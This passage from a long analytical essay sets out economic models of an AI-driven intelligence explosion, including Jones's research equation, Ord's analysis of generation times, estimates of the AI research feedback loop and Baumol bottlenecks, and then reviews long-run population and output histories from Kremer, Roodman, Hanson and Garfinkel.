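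Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, while doubling the level of technology halves it. Growth therefore stays steady through one doubling of technology only if the number of researchers quadruples. If their number stops rising, the growth rate falls towards zero. Jones attributes steady modern growth to exponential growth in the number of researchers. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but the long-run pace depends on growth in the research workforce, which the model takes as given.

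The ratio λ/β, known as the return to research, combines the two effects. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines it plainly: if research inputs grow at some percentage a year, outputs grow at that percentage times the return. In the example the return is 0.5, so a research workforce growing at 4 per cent a year produces technological growth of 2 per cent. (Forethought, a research group, writes this ratio as *r*. It is a different number from the exponent *r* above, although the two cross 1 at the same moment.)

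Anything that makes *L* depend on *A* can change the outcome. In Michael Kremer's model of the very long run, *L* depends on *A* through population, which leads to hyperbolic growth. AI would make *L* depend on *A* more directly.

### When AI supplies the researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. To put this into Jones's model, let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply. If AI does all the research, the workforce *L* is computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

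growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, the yearly change in *A* depends on *A* to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ exceeds β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. Otherwise the growth rate stays constant or falls, even though humans are not slowing the machines down.

If λ is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings take just under six years, and the model reaches infinity before the end of the eighth year. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and ten take about twenty years. Nobody can yet measure λ and β well enough to tell these cases apart. Published central estimates of the return to research in software range from about 0.8 to 4.

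The model also treats an efficient AI as equivalent to many ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord says the equation describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence altogether, which makes it something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on becoming smarter. Both points seem right. The equation could overstate growth if research needs abilities that no group of weak systems has, and understate it if AI acquires abilities that no group of people has.

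### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Ord shows that some formulas produce growth between exponential and singular, which the simple formula cannot. In his main counterexample, the yearly change in *A* is proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their community grew.

If such a quantity starts at 2 and doubles in the first year, its yearly values are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each the square of the one before. After ten years it has 309 digits, but it remains finite at every date. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this equation in a 2003 discussion because it gave very fast growth without requiring infinite knowledge from a finite world.

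In equations where change happens continuously, growth of this sort occupies only a narrow range between exponential and singular growth. A process would leave that range if ideas were slightly harder to find or slightly more effort were duplicated. But AI research improves in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train, test and deploy each model before it can help build the next one. When Ord includes these steps in the mathematics, this sort of growth becomes the normal case.

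### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ord traces the calculation in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, in which computers speed up their own designers, to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In this calculation, successive doublings of computing speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so the speed reaches infinity after 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 3 months, because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip however quickly its designers think. The first four doublings take the same time as before, 3 years and 9 months in total. After that, speed doubles every 3 months.

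| Years from start | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling time halves without limit | Doubling time halves, with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | none | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | none | 8,192 |

The floor removes the singularity and leaves exponential growth, but at a much higher rate than before. Speed used to rise by 41 per cent a year and now rises sixteenfold each year. Data from only the first four doublings would not be enough to tell which of the two right-hand columns applied.

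Whether a singularity occurs also depends on how fast the time per generation shrinks. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who refined Solomonoff's model, noticed that the speed-up need not be exponential. If the second generation of machines runs four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, about 3.3 years if the first takes two. If they run only two, three and four times as fast, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs.

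Ord's theorem generalizes this. Growth through a feedback loop is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and *A* eventually passes every limit as the generations continue. If the generation time is fixed, or can't fall below some minimum above zero, growth can never become singular, however much each generation adds.

One of Ord's pairs of examples shows that whether a process is singular is a poor guide to how fast it grows. In the first process, generations take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the process isn't singular. If *A* starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 within two years and a number with 620 digits about a month after the two-year mark. In the second process, generation times shrink very slightly faster, and each generation adds less than the last (1, then ½,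 then ⅓). This process is singular, but *A* has only reached about 3 after two years and takes another century to reach infinity. The first process is plainly more alarming for anyone worried about the next decade.

### Ord's phases and the continuation view

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are quick: an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But such loops improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of gains. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips would take decades. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to pass through four phases:

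1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at the usual pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Progress nears a ceiling and levels off in a logistic curve.

Ord lists limits on silicon chips, neural networks and training data, each of which could stop progress well before any limit on intelligence itself does.

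This is close to the continuation view. Phases 1 and 3 follow the same growth law with different doubling times, and the super-exponential phase connects them. Comparing only the shape of the curve before and after, the episode would look like a faster version of the past, but machines would by then be doing the inventing. The transition could also be abrupt. In the example with a floor, the doubling time falls from 2 years to 3 months in less than four years.

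Growth in phase 3 is steady only if each generation improves *A* by the same percentage, an assumption Ord calls "quite plausible" but supports with no data. If the percentage kept growing, progress would remain super-exponential even with a fixed generation time, as when a quantity squares itself every year. If ideas became harder to find and the percentage shrank, the fast exponential growth would fade as soon as the generation time stopped falling. A floor on generation times is therefore enough to rule out a singularity, but not to determine whether growth is then exponential.

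### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to compare the threshold with data. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight AI assistance to full automation. They instead use "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

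In their core loop, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve algorithms faster. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. A gain at the start passes through every link in turn, so the loop's strength is the product of the elasticities, and one weak link can keep it below the threshold.

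For the calibration they rearrange the condition so that a product of three numbers must exceed 1:

- The return to research comes out at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests.
- The response of research effort to capabilities is unknown, so they ask how large it would have to be.

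Reaching the threshold would take about 15 per cent more research effort for every point on the index (1 divided by 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period since early 2025, when coding agents (AI systems that write and run code largely by themselves) appeared. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in that time, and its engineers reported becoming about four times as productive. That is 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of between 0.5 and 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's output is only part of what research needs.

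That conclusion is uncertain. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the same paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the newer figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. Research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and according to the paper the effect was increasing during that time.

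In a note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and say they intend it as a first draft. They list many reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

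### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists call the number of new infections each case causes the reproduction number, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, but half of that gain is lost in testing, training and deployment. The improvement also uses up easy ideas, which lowers productivity by 1 per cent. The reproduction number is then 3 × ½ ÷ 1, or 1.5.

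In the simplest case, with constant values and no delay, Burtsev's equation becomes Jones's and the reproduction number is λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues' condition reduces to the same comparison of λ with β. The two September papers add different things to this comparison, but both assume that feedback competes with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because the threshold follows from that shared assumption, the papers are not independent evidence that it exists.

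Burtsev adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the better research it leads to. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small extra gain can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 every year. More money and more researchers bring the system closer to that limit but cannot push it past. This agrees with Ord's result about generation times. The delay also makes it easy to miss the reproduction number passing 1, because amplification just above 1 is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Conversely, a huge investment can produce very fast progress even when the reproduction number is well below 1.

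He also shows that improvement may become self-sustaining across laboratories before it does so within any one of them. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories generates 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at its rival. Each laboratory's gains would die away if it worked alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss a self-sustaining loop in the industry.

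As AI nears the limits of a research approach, ideas get harder to find and Burtsev's reproduction number falls back below 1. A new approach can raise it again, so growth might come in bursts. He illustrates the possibilities with scenarios whose parameters he chose rather than estimated. Without feedback, AI reaches broadly human ability after 24 years and far surpasses it after 96. With the strongest feedback, this takes 4.5 years and just under 5 years. Even with the mildest feedback, which never raises the reproduction number to 1, AI far surpasses human ability 22 years earlier than without feedback, though it reaches human level less than three years earlier.

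### A large speed-up without a runaway loop

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year with human researchers, so that each doubling counts as a year's progress. AI then takes over all the research, and the pace immediately increases tenfold. Computing power stays fixed, and the return to research is 0.7, well below the threshold.

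In Jones's equation with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, the first year brings 5.4 years of progress, the second 2.5, the third 1.6 and the fourth 1.2. In the fifth year the pace drops just below the old one. There is no explosion and the growth rate falls from the first day, but society has to absorb more than a decade of progress in four years.

If computing power keeps growing, feedback raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose that the human research workforce used to grow by 30 per cent a year, so that with a return of 0.7 technology grew by 21 per cent. If AI then does the research and computing power also grows by 30 per cent a year, the AI workforce grows by that 30 per cent plus whatever better software adds. Technology growth settles at 70 per cent, because the workforce then grows by 100 per cent (30 from chips and 70 from software), and 0.7 times 100 is 70. In general, feedback below the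 threshold multiplies the growth rate by 1 divided by (1 minus the return to research). A return of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, 0.7 more than triples it and 0.9 makes it ten times as high.

This is the continuation view in its purest mathematical form: exponential growth before, exponential growth after, and a higher rate.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation study by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, covers both sides of the threshold. They hold computing power fixed and ask how much faster AI would progress in the year after it takes over the software side of AI research. They conclude that progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. They warn against trusting the exact numbers.

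### The bottleneck argument

All the calculations so far assume AI can do every research task or treat research as one kind of work. The strongest economic case against runaway growth starts from the fact that research involves many kinds of work. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when the piece was written. As factories become more productive, goods get cheaper, while concerts, nursing and teaching take up a growing share of what people spend. Overall economic growth then depends increasingly on the activities that improve slowly.

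Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. According to Tadepalli's summary, they found that rapid progress in some tasks cannot keep an economy accelerating while other essential tasks lag behind, which is why they emphasise full automation. In more recent work, Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links".

Tadepalli's model quantifies the argument. The earlier rule that automating nine-tenths of the work can speed up research at most tenfold assumed that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For example, they can sometimes run a cheap experiment instead of thinking carefully about which experiment to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions. They usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67 in growth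 models with AI.

The table applies Tadepalli's equation with an elasticity of 0.5. Research output is measured relative to its level when people do everything, which is set to 1, and AI labour is measured as a multiple of the human workforce.

| AI labour | Output with 90% of tasks automated | Output with 99% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 |
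| unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the first hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output to 55, but a second hundredfold increase less than doubles it, because the people doing the remaining tenth of the tasks now limit output. A feedback loop that only made AI cheaper to run would stall at this point.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar stall within software. If two processes each use half of the computing power and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining use. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the gains it is good at finding.

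### The reply from those who expect explosive growth

The bottleneck argument is hard to fault if the list of human tasks is fixed, but people who expect an explosion reply that the list would shrink. In the table, moving from 90 to 99 per cent automation raises the ceiling a hundredfold. If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, the ceiling keeps rising, perhaps fast enough that it never limits growth.

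Tadepalli shows that this can be enough even if people always keep some share of the work, as long as that share keeps shrinking quickly. The limit on growth is therefore easier to remove than when the human share is stuck at some small number. In his model, AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough and also get cheaper fast enough on the tasks it already does. If it only takes over more tasks, the same computing power is spread ever more thinly.

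He estimates the speed of automation from the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in its tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, automation scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07, and both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. If he is right, the weak links that Jones worries about are less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI.

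The automation score relies on the bold assumption that 96 mostly software-based test tasks are a guide to all of AI research. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways other than length, such as how clearly success can be defined. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the limits that computing power places on AI companies' experiments.

Tom Davidson, in earlier work on economic growth, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a review of the arguments, give a broader reply. A richer economy can build more factories, but it cannot quickly add more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all human jobs, the economy could produce workers too, which would remove the shortage that usually slows growth.

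Suppose machines do all the work, people invest a quarter of output in more machines, and every 3 dollars of machinery yields 1 dollar of output a year. Output and the stock of machines both grow by about 8 per cent a year before wear and tear, even without new technology. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to about 17 per cent. Every further improvement raises the growth rate again, so in this economy even slow technological progress makes growth accelerate.

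Cunningham and colleagues include loops of this kind in their fullest model. Better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for chips and data, and those produce better AI. They note that such loops could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. But these loops are slower because they depend on construction, power grids and politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Progress in a laboratory could also speed up without faster economic growth, if AI became very good at improving code, where a computer can check the result, but stayed mediocre at work whose quality is hard to judge.

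Supporters of explosive growth disagree about where it would start. Erdil considers explosive growth in the whole economy plausible, but he and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only explosion would last for more than a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports their view but disagrees, predicting several successive tenfold gains. If efficiency doubled every three months, one tenfold gain would take ten months and three in a row would take two and a half years.

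## Population and output over the very long run

The loop between technology and research is far older than AI. For most of history, better tools and crops fed more people, and some of those people improved the tools and crops further. If that loop accelerated growth, the acceleration should appear in estimates of population and output over thousands of years.

### Where the early numbers come from

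Early figures for world population are reconstructions, because nobody took a census of the world before modern times. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assembled a series from one million BC to 1990. From 1920 onward he relied mainly on the United Nations. For 10,000 BC to 1900 he used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who added up other people's estimates for separate regions. Those estimates are based on documents such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the period since about 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for earlier periods. The oldest figures in Kremer's series come from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey.

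In this series, world population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500, 1.6 billion in 1900 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Kremer also printed three other series, which differ widely for the distant past.

| Millions of people | 4000 BC | Year 1 | 1000 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 7 | 170 | 265 | 425 |
| Deevey | 86.5 | 133 | – | – |
| Clark | – | 256 (year 14) | 280 | 427 |
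| Durand | – | 300 | 310 | 510 |

The two estimates for 4000 BC differ by a factor of twelve, and the estimates for the year 1 differ by a factor of more than two. By 1500, the three remaining estimates are within about 20 per cent of one another.

Series for world output inherit these problems. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) extended one back to one million BC. He started from Kremer's population figures and, where he had no income data, estimated income per person from the speed of population growth. His early output figures are therefore population guesses multiplied by income guesses derived from the same population series. Angus Maddison's widely used figures also rely on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the book *What We Owe the Future*. Agreement between the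 two series is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's model starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. It then takes three steps:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
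2. People have more surviving children when food is plentiful, until crowding on limited land pushes income back to a fixed level. This is Thomas Malthus's assumption, and it means that technology determines how many people can live.
3. Population therefore grows in step with technology. If land accounts for about a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

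Together these steps make the growth rate of population, *P*, equal to a constant *c* times *P* itself. The hyperbola follows in two lines:

yearly change in P = c × P², so 1/P falls by c every year

P = 1 ÷ (c × the number of years left until 1/P reaches zero)

This is the general growth equation with an exponent of 2. Population doubles whenever the number of years left halves. With 400 years left, the first doubling takes 200 years, the next 100 and the one after that 50.

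Kremer's figures come close to this after 1500. Starting from 425 million, the population took about 290 years to double, then about 120, then about 60. A fourth doubling in 30 years would have brought it to 6.8 billion by about 1996, but in 1990 it was only 5.3 billion.

The electrical engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had noticed the pattern decades earlier. In a 1960 article in *Science*, they fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. As of October 2026, the population is growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

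They also had a serious argument, which Roodman (2020) sets out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Under exponential growth, two groups that each grow by 1 per cent a year will still grow by 1 per cent a year after they merge. But people copy one another's inventions, so a larger connected population should grow faster.

Kremer tested the idea by comparing the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model implies. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, he should have found no relationship. The three alternative population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

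The result holds even if ideas become harder to find. If each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate would rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, and the curve would still reach infinity, but more slowly.

### Populations cut off by rising seas

A correlation between population and its growth could have many causes, so Kremer looked for a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If each part began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared them around 1500, just after Columbus's voyages ended the separation.

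| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. Kremer ranks the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, behind the Old World. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If all orderings of the five regions were equally likely, this one would have a 1 in 120 chance.

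That figure overstates the strength of the evidence. A large landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. The match also required population to affect growth six times as strongly as in his historical data. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with a theory in which technology improves at its own pace everywhere.

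The test works only for isolated societies. Kremer remarks that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of it.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky discoveries, whose effects can last for centuries. David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included them in his model as random shocks to growth at every moment. The growth rate of world output in the model also depends on a constant for depreciation and on output raised to a power *B*. *B* is the exponent of the general growth equation minus 1, so growth tends to accelerate if *B* is above 0. Kremer's rule corresponds to a *B* of 1.

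Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and got a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If we leave out the shocks and the constant, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of independent observations should fall in that range. The fit may be this close because the estimates for ancient times are smoother than the actual history was.

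In the model's median projection from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047. If the model is true, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. AI might make the economy grow enormously, or the economy might collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources.

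In a later draft, Roodman reports that both the surge of the nineteenth century and the stable growth of recent decades depart from the model's predictions. By a rough calculation, a curve with a *B* of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 should, without shocks, have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year.

### Hanson's eras

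Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes much the same history as long stretches of steady growth separated by sudden shifts. Hanson fitted DeLong's output series with several exponential curves instead of one hyperbola, and replaced Deevey's oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence. His preferred version has three eras.

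| Era | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting (foraging) | about 2 million BC | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The date for industry is so late because the transition was slow. Farming replaced foraging abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming complemented each other. In Hanson's model, the economy of 2000 was therefore still in the middle of the transition, with a doubling time of about 15 years that was falling towards 6.3 years. A simpler version of the model gives industry a doubling time of 15 years from 1903, after an intermediate era with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this intermediate era hard to interpret.

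He attributes the jumps to faster ways of growing that start in a small part of the economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1 per cent of output and doubles every year, while the rest doubles every 15 years. After three years, overall growth has risen only from about 4.8 to 5.4 per cent a year. After 11 years, the new sector is larger than everything else. Overall growth therefore appears to jump, even though each part has grown at a steady rate.

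The simpler version missed the data by 1.8 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But it had eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each of four curves), while a hyperbola has about three, so some of its closer fit comes from flexibility. Hanson's preferred model, like Roodman's, has also overpredicted growth since then. It had growth speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time, so output should have doubled in well under the 19 years it took after 2000.

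### Can the data tell a curve from a few jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel checks the evidence for hyperbolic growth and calls most of the data from before modern times extremely unreliable. As far as he could trace them, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

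The evidence that population growth accelerated before industrialization is fragile. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If Durand's estimate of 300 million for the year 1 replaces Kremer's 170 million, the two rates become 0.043 and 0.037 per cent, and the acceleration disappears. Kremer's series is also uneven. It shows the population doubling to 100 million in the 500 years before 500 BC and then taking about 1,100 years to double again.

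In the discussion under his essay, Garfinkel also reports a regression on the population figures up to 1700. He assumed that the growth rate was proportional to a power of population, and estimated that power at between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. Roodman replied that any power above 0 still makes population infinite within a finite time, so rejecting 1 does not rule that out. Both points are correct, and the range is too wide to show whether growth was faster than exponential.

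Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted most of the criticism of the data but argued that if the figures from before 1500 are worthless, they are not evidence against gradual acceleration either. The better figures since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries, a pattern that a few clean exponentials fit badly. A model with several eras also needs more adjustable numbers, so it should have to fit the data better to be equally believable. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a worldwide transition to follow a clean curve. For example, the spread of American crops such as maize and potatoes probably raised population growth after 1500 for reasons that had little to do with the number of inventors.

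Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his smooth model only to data up to 1700, it implied a roughly one in ten chance that world output would be as high as it was in 1820. The 1820 level is therefore mildly surprising under the model, but not surprising enough to reject it.

Garfinkel's case against the old figures is convincing, and it weakens both Kremer's and Hanson's readings, which depend on them. Even without those figures, it is almost certain that growth was much slower in the ancient world than it is now, because growth of even 1 per cent a year would have turned 4 million people into far more than the Earth could hold within a couple of thousand years.

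### Why the acceleration stopped

Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 2019. By Kremer's estimate, today's population of about 8 billion should be growing by about 4 per cent a year, which would double it about every 17 years.

Kremer's fuller model explains the change without assuming a shortage of food or resources. His simple version assumes that population adjusts to technology at once, but raising children takes time and families can have only so many. As technology improved faster, population could not keep up, and income per person rose. Rising incomes at first led families to have more surviving children, but at higher incomes they had fewer, because time spent on children meant giving up higher wages and parents invested more in each child's education. Technology kept raising output, but higher output no longer increased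 the population.

*1960*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, dates the end of the trend to about 1960. According to the post, the doubling time of the world economy had until then been falling along a line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. Garfinkel has doubts about the earlier points on that line, so the date of the slowdown is better established than the trend that preceded it.

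Falling birth rates explain why growth stopped accelerating better than they explain why it then stayed so steady. Roodman points out that American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even though American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Part of the answer may be that the United States, like Belgium, uses ideas from around the world. Francis Heylighen, whose work Sandberg reviews, interprets the departure from the hyperbola in the 1970s as a shift from having many children to investing more in each, which could keep technology advancing with fewer births.

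AI might restore the feedback loop between output and the number of workers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population cannot double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machine intelligence could replace human labour. A richer economy could then build more computers to run AI workers, which would take much less time than raising children.

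Historical data cannot show how strong such a loop would be, because Kremer's estimate is for people who needed land and food. AI workers would need chips and electricity, and so would face different bottlenecks.

### Where the breaks fall

On the hyperbolic reading, the same growth law has held throughout history, with growth speeding up from century to century. This is a strong form of the continuation view. Roodman's graph plots output against the years remaining until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves along a straight line. The only break comes at the end, where the formula gives infinite output and can no longer hold. That break need not be an explosion. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, expects change to begin slowing after the singular date.

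Hanson's history has at least two breaks, and growth in one era is a poor guide to growth in the next. A Roman economist with perfect statistics would have measured a doubling time of about 900 years and had no reason to expect the 15-year doubling time that came later. According to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, this implies that growth may be slower for now than a hyperbola would suggest, but that the world may at some point enter a new and much faster era. On this reading, someone who expects the future to resemble the past should expect another break.

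Hanson calculates that the economy would double about every one to two weeks if the next speed-up matches earlier ones. He gets this by applying three past speed-ups to the industrial era, one of which compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. Three speed-ups are far too few to support such a precise forecast, and they are even less useful for predicting when the next one would happen.

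Roodman noticed that Hanson's logic implies further eras after the next one. Suppose each era lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last. If the next era doubles output every two weeks, it lasts about four months, and the one after that lasts less than a day. Infinitely many eras then fit into a finite time, so Hanson's model also reaches a singularity if the breaks continue this way. It differs most from the hyperbola in the years before the next break, when the hyperbola predicts a rising growth rate and Hanson's model predicts a constant one once the industrial transition is complete.

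## Lists of milestones and counts of patents and papers

Population and output measure technology only indirectly, through the people it feeds and the goods it helps make. Counting inventions seems more direct. Researchers have counted them using short lists of major events, encyclopaedias, and databases of millions of patents and papers, but their results differ even on whether the pace of invention is rising or falling.

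### Kurzweil's charts of great events

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next event took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. To address the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil drew a second chart from fifteen lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and it also showed a nearly straight line.

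A third version uses milestones that Modis, the physicist who fits logistic curves, had distilled from thirteen lists. These are the most recent ones.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 |
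| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane | 100 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – |

Apart from the last gap, each is roughly half the age of the milestone before it. Korotayev turned this regularity into a formula. He divided one year by each gap to get the number of milestones per year, and found that

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − the year)

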